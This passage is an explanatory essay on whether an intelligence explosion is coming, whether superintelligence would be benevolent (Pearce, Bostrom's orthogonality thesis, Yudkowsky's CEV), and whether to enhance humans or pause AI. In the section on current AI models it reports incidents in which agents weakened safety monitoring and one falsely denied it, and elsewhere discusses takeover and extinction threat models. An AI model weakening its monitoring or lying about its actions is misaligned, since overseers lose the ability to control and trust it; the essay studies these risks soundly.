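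AI's lack of judgement could limit the loop. If people still have to do a fraction f of the work at their old speed, AI cannot speed up the work overall by more than a factor of 1/f. If f is a fifth, the limit is fivefold, even if AI does everything else instantly. Cotra's tenfold estimate would mean that this fraction was already a tenth or less at Anthropic. The limit disappears if AI learns judgement too.

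Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. In their test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations will set. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials unless regulators found a better way to test drugs. This argument favours gradual change in society, but it doesn't determine the value of k inside an AI company.

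The evidence makes a fizzle unlikely in the near term and shows that progress has sped up at least once recently. It fits a faster exponential about as well as the start of an explosion. If the pace doubled again within a year without faster growth in chips, that would be strong evidence that k is above 1. Progress that settled at the new rate would favour Kurzweil's view.

Some of the older forecasts are already due for judgement:

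| Forecaster | Forecast | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and no later than 2030 | Late on the thirty-year date; AI surpasses experts at some tasks but still lacks their judgement at others |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computers match the brain's raw power in 2021; once AI is as capable as people, its speed doubles after two years, then one, then half a year | Hardware arrived roughly on time, but the runaway doublings did not; Yudkowsky has disowned his early writings |
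| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | On course, and some forecasters expect it sooner |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Brains linked to the cloud in the 2030s and the singularity in 2045 | Not yet due; the nanobots he expects do not exist |
| Soares of MIRI, 2026 | More than a 50 percent chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade | Open until 2036; faster AI research makes an early danger more plausible but does not show that it would be fatal |
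| Pearce, 2012 | Adults edit their own genes to become more intelligent later this century; inherited change takes centuries | Not yet due; no gene edit has made a healthy adult more intelligent |

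## Would greater intelligence bring benevolence?

How greater intelligence affects everyone else will depend on what the most intelligent minds want, however fast intelligence grows. Pearce expects a full-spectrum superintelligence to be kind because it would feel other beings' pain as its own. MIRI thinks a machine could understand pain perfectly and still not want to prevent it. Kurzweil expects AI to carry human values because people made it and will merge with it.

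### Feeling another person's pain

Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a touch when they see someone else being touched. If they see a stranger cut a finger, they may feel a stab of pain too. Pearce would like people to engineer a more general form of this ability into themselves, so that they also shared one another's pleasures and fears. Deliberate cruelty would then be almost impossible, because hurting someone else would feel like hurting oneself. Pearce regards indifference to pain as a kind of ignorance as well as a moral fault. In his view, pain is a real feature of the world, so a mind that represented the world completely would have to care about it.

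Pearce also considers simpler ways to make people kinder. The drug MDMA (ecstasy) makes users affectionate, but it wears off and may damage neurons. Raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust, might make people easier to exploit and, by strengthening loyalty to their own group, more hostile to outsiders. Machines that let people read each other's minds would reveal so many unkind thoughts that he expects most relationships to collapse. He admits that every biological remedy is slow and expects centuries of messy political compromises. Biologically enhanced empathy therefore could not protect anyone from a machine built in the next few decades.

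A mind that felt everyone's pain might still do terrible things, because it would have a reason to end the pain, and killing someone painlessly would end it too. Pearce partly accepts this. He doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living in their present form, and says it might turn a person into "a blissful smart angel".

Pearce goes further in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his comments on the website LessWrong. A superintelligence that wanted to maximise happiness might convert people into "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. He writes that if he expected an explosion in machine intelligence and did not want to be converted, he might regard AI researchers who believe in maximising happiness as a severe danger. So benevolence in his sense would protect people from suffering without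 guaranteeing that they survived as human beings.

### Sadists, sociopaths and primitive synaesthetes

Pearce argues that sadists misunderstand the pain they enjoy causing, although they seem to be a clear case of people who understand it. In his view, the victim's panic contains no pleasure, so if a sadist's brain releases opioids at the sight of it, the sadist's picture of the panic is wrong. Pearce compares this to stimulating a part of the brain that makes everything seem funny. Even one's own child drowning would then seem funny, although it isn't.

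This does not cover a sadist who represents the victim's panic accurately and then enjoys how bad it is. The enjoyment would be a response to the panic and need not be part of how the sadist represents it. Pearce's ideal mind has to make the same distinction. If it felt only a stranger's pain, it would not know that the pain was a stranger's, so it needs a further thought about whose pain it is. A mind that can have further thoughts about a pain might also have different attitudes to it.

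Pearce concedes that psychopaths can know that their victims suffer, and can often predict people better than those people predict themselves. He thinks they are nevertheless deluded, because each feels like the centre of the universe, an illusion most people have in a milder form. But someone can accept that no point of view is special in physics and still care more about their own child than about a stranger's. Pearce needs a further premise, that rational agents give equal weight to equally strong preferences whoever has them, and a psychopath can reject that premise without getting any facts wrong.

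Pearce also concedes that "evil" mirror-touch synaesthetes could exist in one sense, because primitive ones would have cognitive limits that stopped them from acting rationally for the good of all. For example, a parent who felt a child's pain at every injection might refuse a vaccine that the child needed. Shared feeling therefore requires good judgement and the aim of helping everyone, and Pearce builds both into his definition of full-spectrum superintelligence. His claim that such a mind would be friendly is then close to true by definition, and it does not show that increasing a mind's intelligence would produce such a mind.

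### The orthogonality thesis

MIRI's answer rests on the orthogonality thesis. As Bostrom (2012) explains it in *The Superintelligent Will*, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. A highly intelligent agent could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

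Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom separates intelligence from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares normally about his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still show great intelligence in arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

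The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which minds AI companies are likely to create. Most of the minds they create might turn out kind even if unkind ones were possible. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* makes a stronger claim: if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and the same holds for any superintelligence they could create directly or indirectly. If that is right, nobody can infer that a machine is moral from its intelligence. But this claim is still about what people could build. To show that they probably will build something dangerous, MIRI needs its separate argument that training rarely produces the goals developers intend.

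### Whether the thesis depends on denying moral facts

Pearce says the orthogonality thesis follows from MIRI's view that value judgements are neither true nor false. If they can be true, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and then act on them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) calls a general form of this argument the "motivating belief objection". Some true beliefs might necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. If so, and if more intelligent beings hold more true beliefs, a superintelligence must have certain goals and cannot have others.

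Bostrom had already answered that the thesis could survive even if there are moral facts and some beliefs do motivate. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the belief. A machine that knows it is wrong to make extra paperclips will still make them if it gains more from the paperclips than it loses from knowing that it is doing wrong. A machine might also be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing resembling human beliefs and desires. So Bostrom's version of the thesis does not need the denial that Pearce attributes to MIRI.

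Pearce's description does not fit Yudkowsky either. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Yudkowsky's later views, a person who asks what is right is asking what an idealised version of themselves would want if it knew all the facts and had considered all the arguments. That question can have a true answer, and Yudkowsky denies only that the answer would motivate every possible mind. A machine could know that killing people was wrong in this sense and not care, just as someone can know the rules of chess without wanting to play.

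*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that Bostrom concedes more in his reply than he seems to. Suppose that moral facts exist and motivate whoever understands them, and that they shape human behaviour so much that nobody can predict people well without understanding them. People would fight hard against a machine that was turning the world into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict their actions. In learning to do so, it would come to understand morality and stop. The essay allows that this would fail if people noticed the machine's plan too late, or if the machine was too powerful for their resistance to matter.

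The argument's weak step is from predicting people to understanding morality. To predict people, a machine has to know what they believe is right, which may differ from what is right. A historian can work out how a medieval court would have treated a heretic without sharing the court's religion. The argument therefore narrows the thesis only if a machine cannot predict people without learning moral facts and those facts motivate every mind that learns them. Neither claim has much support.

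### Pearce and Yudkowsky on the paperclip maximiser

Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2013, in the comments under *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction to the theory of rational choice on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had read Pearce at sixteen and had once agreed with him. Pearce first objected to an example in which a woman named Jane rationally chooses a hamburger. He said that Jane had ignored a cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. He argued that people who save for a pension already act on the preferences of a future self, which they cannot feel now, so a rational person should not ignore a cow's preferences just because she cannot feel them. The comparison shows that people can act on preferences they do not feel, but not that reason requires them to count every such preference.

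In the discussion, Yudkowsky described a paperclip-making machine as a program that predicts the results of its possible actions and always chooses the one that should lead to the most paperclips. It chooses changes to its own code the same way. It could model exactly how happiness works in a human brain, and why people write essays about it, without being happy or sympathetic.

Pearce answered that such a machine would not really understand agony. He argued that a machine that did would stop causing it, just as someone building a perpetual motion machine stops once they understand the second law of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard Pearce did not understand paperclip maximisers, because if he did, he would feel compelled to make paperclips. Yudkowsky thought happiness seems desirable in itself only because that is how a human mind represents its own motivation.

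To show that pleasure and pain are special, Pearce imagined a person whom scientists had conditioned to adore paperclips. If they blocked the reward chemicals in this person's brain, the paperclips would lose their appeal, and the person would see that the appeal had come from the pleasure. Agony, Pearce argued, is bad without being attached to any object. This is a reasonable account of a human with a strange obsession, but Yudkowsky's program has no reward chemicals to block and does not choose paperclips because they feel good.

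A paperclip maximiser has no egocentric bias to correct, so Pearce's charge of self-centredness does not apply to it either. It does not favour its own pleasure or survival, and it would melt itself down if that led to more paperclips in the end.

Some of Pearce's evidence counts against him. He pointed out that drugs can produce bliss without desire, and that other changes to the brain can produce desire without pleasure. If pleasure and desire can occur separately, a mind might also feel pain without wanting to prevent it. Some people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, say they feel pain but do not mind it. Pearce could reply that they have lost the awfulness of pain, which is what matters to him. But he would still have to show that when one part of a mind feels this awfulness, that part controls what the mind does.

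Another commenter suggested that, to predict people accurately, a machine might run models of them so detailed that the models themselves suffered. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. The machine would then contain real agony, but the agony would not change its behaviour unless the suffering models had some control over its choices. Pearce admitted that he was "floundering" when he tried to explain how a mind that valued both pleasure and paperclips would choose between them.

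The two men disagree less about the danger than this suggests. Pearce grants that an unconscious machine might turn cows and people into paperclips without understanding what it was doing. But he denies that such a machine should be called superintelligent, and his argument about the off switch shows that he doubts it could defeat people. People can care about suffering without sharing his view of motivation. Alan Dawrst, who also writes mostly about suffering, said in the interview *Worlds of Suffering* (2008) that abstract moral principles had nothing to do with why he cared, and that he knew of nothing he could say to win over a paperclip maximiser.

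### Whose values would a merged mind keep?

Kurzweil expects superintelligence to have good values from the start, so his view does not depend on intelligence producing kindness. In his 2005 book, he wrote that the best way to give future AI the values of liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge was to promote them in society now. When people merge with AI, those values should come with them.

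Not all of human civilisation's values are benevolent. By Pearce's count, people killed more than 100 million other people and billions of animals in the twentieth century. Merging with machines would give new abilities to cruel people as well as kind ones, so Kurzweil's argument does not ease Pearce's worry about unmodified human nature.

A good person might not stay good after merging. Bostrom thinks a digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement made it superintelligent, but he warns that copying, running or enhancing the mind could easily corrupt those motives. Kurzweil's millionfold gain takes about twenty doublings. If a person's values had a 95 percent chance of surviving each doubling, and the risks were independent, they would have a 36 percent chance of surviving all twenty. Whoever supplied the cloud part of the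 mind could also influence what the person wanted, much as Nourbakhsh feared that gene-editing companies would influence their customers.

People who refused to merge would not be part of these minds. If Kurzweil is right, they would live among beings with a million times their computing power, and their safety would depend on how those beings chose to treat them. Human values are only limited reassurance, because people who hold them keep pigs in factory farms.

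A binding agreement might protect them better. Bostrom notes that an agent able to change its own goals might make keeping its promises a final goal, so that others would trust it. People could demand this commitment from anyone about to merge. But they would need a way to check that it was real, and they would have to insist on it while those planning to merge still needed their cooperation.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

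If neither intelligence nor ancestry guarantees good values, someone has to decide what a superintelligence should aim for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to answer this without letting programmers impose their own opinions. He begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but not help him, because in an important sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition.

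Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the idea to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes they shared. If Fred wanted to kill a neighbour out of hatred, but also wished to be free of hatred, his extrapolated volition would not include the killing.

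Yudkowsky lists three ways in which the extrapolation could go wrong:

- **Spread:** the AI cannot predict what someone would want.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.
- **Distance:** the result is so far from the person's present views that they could not understand it.

Under this method, a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. The AI would need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely", for example by shutting the AI down.

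Yudkowsky no longer intends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for the first superintelligence. Arbital describes it as far too complicated for that, but as something people might agree to try later, after a more limited AI had got them out of immediate danger.

### Would humanity's wishes converge, and would animals count?

Pearce doubts that CEV would give a single answer. He compares it to Rousseau's "General Will" and predicts that people who signed up to it would have countless ideas of what it meant. They would need a "meta-CEV" to reconcile those ideas. Many of their beliefs are also false or contradictory, and he does not see how anyone could turn them into one consistent set of goals.

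CEV's defenders reply that complete agreement is unnecessary. Nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings. This reply works for disasters that almost everyone opposes, but it is less helpful for questions such as whether to replace human beings with happier successors. Pearce and his critics might still disagree about that after learning every relevant fact.

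The programmers would also have to choose a method of extrapolation, and different methods could give different answers. If the first result looked absurd, they could try another method. But Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts they would probably accept the first answer whose flaws they could not see.

Pearce also objects that CEV is based only on human volition. He suggests that "human-friendly" superintelligence may one day sound like "Aryan-friendly" superintelligence, and points out that a pig is at least as sentient as a human toddler. Arbital's answer is that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet their needs, so even a small minority who strongly objected should be able to stop it. That might well end factory farming. It would do less for wild animals, because rescuing them from hunger and predators would mean remaking nature, and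 CEV requires more agreement to take an action than to prevent one. Both farm and wild animals would depend on enough people caring about them.

Giving strong minorities so much influence can also be dangerous. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes, in which everyone bargains and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1 percent of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Counting heaven as 1 and an empty future as 0, the expected value of letting the talks fail is

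0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A future that includes hell is worse than nothing for the other 99 percent, so they would do better to give the cruel minority the entire future in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this bargaining rule, and that anyone who might miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliable enough to build CEV.

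Pearce proposes instead to raise everyone's baseline mood and leave most of their values alone. He says people could accept this whatever their religion or moral theory. But Yudkowsky told Pearce in 2013 that he, Yudkowsky, did not really want to be extremely happy all the time, so not everyone would agree to Pearce's proposal either.

### The values of current AI models

Developers have some success in training AI to behave according to chosen values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document explains why Claude should act in certain ways and reserves firm rules for a few especially serious matters. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical principles. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, so it does not assume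 that its training has worked.

OpenAI's published incidents show why that caution is sensible. Fortune reported 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. A few days later, OpenAI described two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. These models can discuss honesty as fluently as most people, so knowing what people mean by honesty evidently does not guarantee honest behaviour.

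None of this settles what a superintelligence would want. Good behaviour in today's models is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which allows for kind minds as well as cruel ones, and people can still correct or switch off a model that misbehaves. The incidents do not refute Pearce either, because his claim is about minds that feel other beings' pain, and he does not think any of these systems feels anything.

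## Should people be enhanced before superintelligent machines are built?

Nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem, which is how to give AI safe goals. One proposal is to make people more intelligent first so that they can solve it. Some old opponents now agree that people should be enhanced. Pearce has long wanted this, and several writers close to MIRI now do too, although Yudkowsky once refused to wait for it.

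### Wei Dai's two thresholds

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, argued for enhancement in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). He reasoned that researchers below some level of intelligence have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence. He thought humans seem "just barely smart enough" to build an unsafe one, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if building a safe one required the same level. A safe machine must also have the right goals, so building it probably requires more intelligence, perhaps more than people have.

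Dai also thought that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe machine first rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent. He suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay AI until they grew up.

One reader objected that knowledge accumulates. Humans invented windmills and later space shuttles, so researchers of ordinary ability might eventually build a safe AI too. Dai answered that his argument assumed limited time. If people can already build an unsafe AI, someone may do so while everyone else is still learning how to build a safe one.

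Dai was arguing against Yudkowsky's position at the time. Yudkowsky had written that he would be "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans built a safe AI first, but that it would be difficult to persuade him to slow down. He compared building AI to building a 747, and enhancing people to inflating a bird to the same size, and warned that if the 747 is easier, waiting for the bird could be fatal. He added that he might "switch jobs" if someone found a way of enhancing people that was easier and safer than AI. Dai replied that trying to build a safe AI could do harm by taking resources from enhancement and making an unsafe AI more likely to come first.

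### MIRI's authors change sides

By January 2024 Yudkowsky had come to support enhancement. MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy update that he and Soares believed humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They wanted people to enhance themselves first, for example by uploading, and then let the smarter people work on alignment. Soares also pointed out that regulators may struggle to judge when AI research is safe enough to resume, but that it is much clearer whether enhancement has succeeded. MIRI still thought it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

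Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, that people can solve the alignment problem in principle but cannot reliably tell whether they have solved it. Alchemists, similarly, thought they had learned to turn lead into gold when they had not. Scientists can usually learn from such errors, but people might not get a second attempt after a superintelligence fails. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they would not.

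This requires good judgement as well as high intelligence, and the two do not always go together. Isaac Newton, for example, spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they want people more able than Newton, but nobody has met such people or knows whether they would judge their own ideas better than he did.

They prefer enhanced humans to AI researchers because they think an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best scientists would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They call humans "pre-aligned" because people share the same basic emotions and kind of brain. The enhanced researchers would need to be intelligent enough to design a safe machine, but not superintelligent themselves.

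Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want people to try other approaches too. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they invite biologists, funders and regulators to contact them. They add that smarter people might lower the risk in other ways, such as designing better treaties.

### Benson-Tilsen's programme

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at MIRI according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), has developed the idea in the most detail. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, his goal is to create many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, or 105 IQ points. On a bell curve, only about one person in a trillion would be that able, so probably nobody alive is. Choosing the best of ten embryos might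 add 2 to 7 points. In a later essay he sets a lower standard of 30 or 50 points.

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) uses what Bostrom calls the reversal test to argue that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce existential risk (X-risk) from AI. The argument is that making everyone less intelligent would not make the world safer, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one. Benson-Tilsen says this is not really a proof, and he later raises a good objection, which is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction might disrupt them.

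He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. For example, a surgeon has to understand the body to operate successfully, but anyone with a knife can cut a patient open. Extra brainpower should therefore help people who are trying to do good more than people who just want to have a large effect. He adds that if millions of geniuses were curing diseases, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AI. He concedes in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that this effect is probably not very large, because many AI developers want money, power or status.

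Benson-Tilsen prefers to start with embryos partly because researchers can learn which genes matter by studying living people. An experiment on one adult's brain might take a year and produce a single result. He says he would probably join an adult enhancement project if someone funded it on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### A means for MIRI's authors, a destination for Pearce

Pearce and Benson-Tilsen could support the same fertility clinic for different reasons. Benson-Tilsen regards going beyond seven standard deviations as an unnecessary risk, since people at that level might be able to deal with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to design a superintelligent machine. For Pearce, the enhanced people and their descendants are the superintelligence, so he has no reason to stop at seven standard deviations. He also wants to raise people's baseline mood, whereas Benson-Tilsen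 focuses on problem-solving ability.

They also disagree about uploading. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a way of enhancing people, but Pearce thinks an upload on a classical computer would have no unified mind. Benson-Tilsen expects uploading to take longer than genetic enhancement and considers it very dangerous.

Pearce also needs AI to keep improving in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that narrow AI for biotechnology might help, but they say enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside" general AI development. In an arms race, even enhanced researchers would probably not have time to make a superintelligence safe.

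### Kurzweil's case for carrying on

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil (2023) explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* why he had not signed. He found the criterion too vague. He also warned that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not, and that a pause would delay progress in medicine, education and renewable energy. He had helped draft guidelines for ethical AI at a conference in 2017, and thought more "tailored" measures could deal with the dangers. In March 2025 he was still counting on technology to solve such problems.

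MIRI's draft treaty addresses the complaint about vagueness. As MIRI summarises it, it would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, so the ban's threshold is far stricter than the limit in the 2023 letter.

Kurzweil and MIRI agree that coordination is difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced a ban elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want a worldwide ban, which countries could enforce with sanctions and, as a last resort, limited military attacks.

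The lost benefits are harder to dismiss. The treaty would still allow narrow systems, but Kurzweil expects the largest gains from AI that surpasses people in general ability. A halt would also delay the merger of people and machines he predicts, which relies on such AI.

Whether a long pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely AI is to cause extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 2.4 billion would die during a forty-year pause. If AI built without the pause would immediately end all those deaths, the pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 30 percentage points to save as many people, on average, out of the eight billion alive today. Soares puts the risk within a decade above 50 percent, so by his estimate a pause that removed most of it would be worthwhile. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent and counted only people alive now would reject the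 pause. The required reduction would be much smaller if AI cured ageing slowly, or if future generations counted too.

### Keeping people and machines level

People might try to keep up with AI instead of stopping it. Randal Koene argued for this in his 2012 chapter on brain emulation, reasoning that selection favours minds that can adapt, but biological brains can change only within narrow limits. If people moved their minds into computers, they could improve themselves as AI does and maintain a competitive balance with it.

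The plan requires brain emulation to be ready at about the same time as superhuman AI, and emulation is now far behind. Keeping up with AI could also change what people are. If uploads that gave up friendship or leisure became more productive, competition might eliminate those that kept them.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposed designing the AI to keep human intelligence level with its own. The machine would improve in steps. At each step it would devise a test comparing its intelligence with that of humans, then find a way to raise human intelligence to the level it was aiming for. It could move on only after people had caught up. Nobody would be superintelligent except in comparison with past generations.

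Cortese preferred this to MIRI's earlier plan of building the first superintelligence and making it friendly. He compared that plan to preventing nuclear weapons by building one first and using it to threaten everyone else. He also thought it undemocratic to let any single mind decide humanity's future, and wrong to bind an intelligent machine permanently to human values.

He claimed that his approach avoided having to give an AI goals that would survive repeated self-improvement. But the machine would have to keep the goal of raising human intelligence through every step, or it could leave people behind. Rivals would also have a reason to skip the human step. If the AI needed three months to improve itself and people needed two years to catch up, waiting for them would make each step nine times as long.

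### Would enhanced people build dangerous AI sooner?

Benson-Tilsen collects the objections to his own programme in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Many gifted people already work on making AI more capable because the work is interesting and well paid, and enhanced people might do the same. They could be particularly good at finding new ideas for AI, and this work is harder to regulate than training large models because it needs only ordinary computers. Alignment might benefit less, because its researchers cannot yet study the machines they are worried about and progress may depend on wisdom and patience as much as on IQ.

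Enhancement would not be enough even if it sped up alignment research as much as AI development. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of work on both, the AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20, which is still too late. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up alignment much more than AI, or if a ban holds AI back.

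Enhancement could also make a ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor research partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Enhancement would increase that number. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, so even a few brilliant researchers working in secret could undermine limits on chips.

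Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter researchers would understand the danger of superintelligent machines and refuse to build them. A commenter on his essay points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the problem. This is evidence that intelligence alone would not change people's priorities, though it is weak evidence about people far more intelligent than anyone alive today.

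### Who would benefit?

A small group of enhanced people could gain great influence, make similar mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the danger of a power grab. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution.

That could work for adults, but parents choosing an embryo cannot know whether the child will be altruistic or want to study AI. As a commenter on Dai's post observed, getting enhanced people to reduce the risk is itself an alignment problem. If a programme produced 1,000 exceptionally able children and 5 percent chose to work on alignment, the field would gain 50 researchers.

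Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be available to everyone, because he thinks it would be impractical and wrong to reserve it for people judged morally good. Wide access would help the majority keep up with anyone who misused it. But it would take time, since the first treatments would probably be expensive, and it would also give more people the ability to build dangerous AI.

### How long would the pause have to last?

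According to a comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, an enhanced child born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher, which means about 2046 to 2051. Ordinary embryo selection would also add too little. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay thinks scientists might develop much stronger enhancement in 5 to 10 years with up to a billion dollars. Another guesses that useful enhancement is about 50 years away, because scientists would want to see one lightly modified generation grow up before trying larger changes.

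Yudkowsky and Soares say the enhanced researchers would then need "years or decades". If that means 10 to 20 years, the faster schedule takes 35 to 55 years in total and ends between 2061 and 2081. An effective treatment for adults could shorten the schedule, but none exists.

Scher and colleagues likewise propose a halt of "potentially decades" and say that five years might not be enough. They would consider lifting it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Countries would also need controls against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the AI.

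Such a long pause would have to be extremely reliable. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting forty years, its chance of failing each year could be at most about one in 380. The draft treaty lets a country withdraw with twelve months' notice, and the United States would hold ten presidential elections over the forty years.

Benson-Tilsen admits that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AI capable of taking over arrives within 15 years, but he argues that hurrying is still worthwhile because nobody can be sure of the date. If such AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, having enhancement ready in 40 years instead of 50 raises the chance that it is ready before the AI arrives by about 5 percentage points (0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰). On the same assumption, however, there is an 87 percent chance that the AI arrives before year 40, so a pause would matter far more than a faster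 enhancement programme.

Even relatively cautious forecasters expect AI to advance faster than this. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, when a child born in 2027 would be 13. Both think that countries that may need a global treaty should stop antagonising China.

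The American government is not close to agreeing to a treaty like the one MIRI proposes. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* that President Trump opposes a slowdown and wants to stay ahead of China. MIRI does not expect countries to adopt its treaty all at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by each tracking the AI chips on its own territory.
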